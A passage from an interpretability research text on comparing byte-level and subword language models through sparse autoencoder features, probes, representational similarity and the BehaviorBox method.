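Features that look alike in byte and subword models may have different origins. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders devote more features to specific tokens. In a subword model, a feature for *great* may therefore just reflect the input token, whereas a byte model would have to build it from five letters. How often features activate isn't directly comparable either. With 4.56 bytes per token, a feature active once per 1,000 tokens in SUBWORD-1B would correspond to one active once per 4,560 bytes in BYTE-1B, assuming one active position each time, so applying the same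 sparsity setting to both models could distort the comparison.

Probes don't transfer directly between separately trained models. BYTE-1B and SUBWORD-1B both have 1,792 numbers in each state, so a probe trained on one would run on the other, but the same direction may not represent the same thing in both. It is fairer to train a probe for each model, apply both at the end of the same words, and compare how far each probe outperforms its own controls. Researchers could also measure how similar each model's states are for each pair of words, then compare those similarities across models instead of comparing the vectors.

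Converted models are more promising because they start from a subword model's weights. Bolmo pools bytes into chunks that almost always match the original tokenizer's tokens, so its main layers process nearly the same positions as Olmo 3's. One could also test whether a probe trained on the original Qwen model still works, unchanged, at the last byte of each word in the flat conversion by Zhang and colleagues.

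An interpreter can also compare models without using their hidden states. *BehaviorBox* (2025) finds contexts where one model predicts better than another by training a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings and the probabilities that different language models give each word. A byte model's probability for a word is the product of the probabilities it gives the word's bytes, so this method could compare byte models with token models, provided both treat the end of a word the same way.
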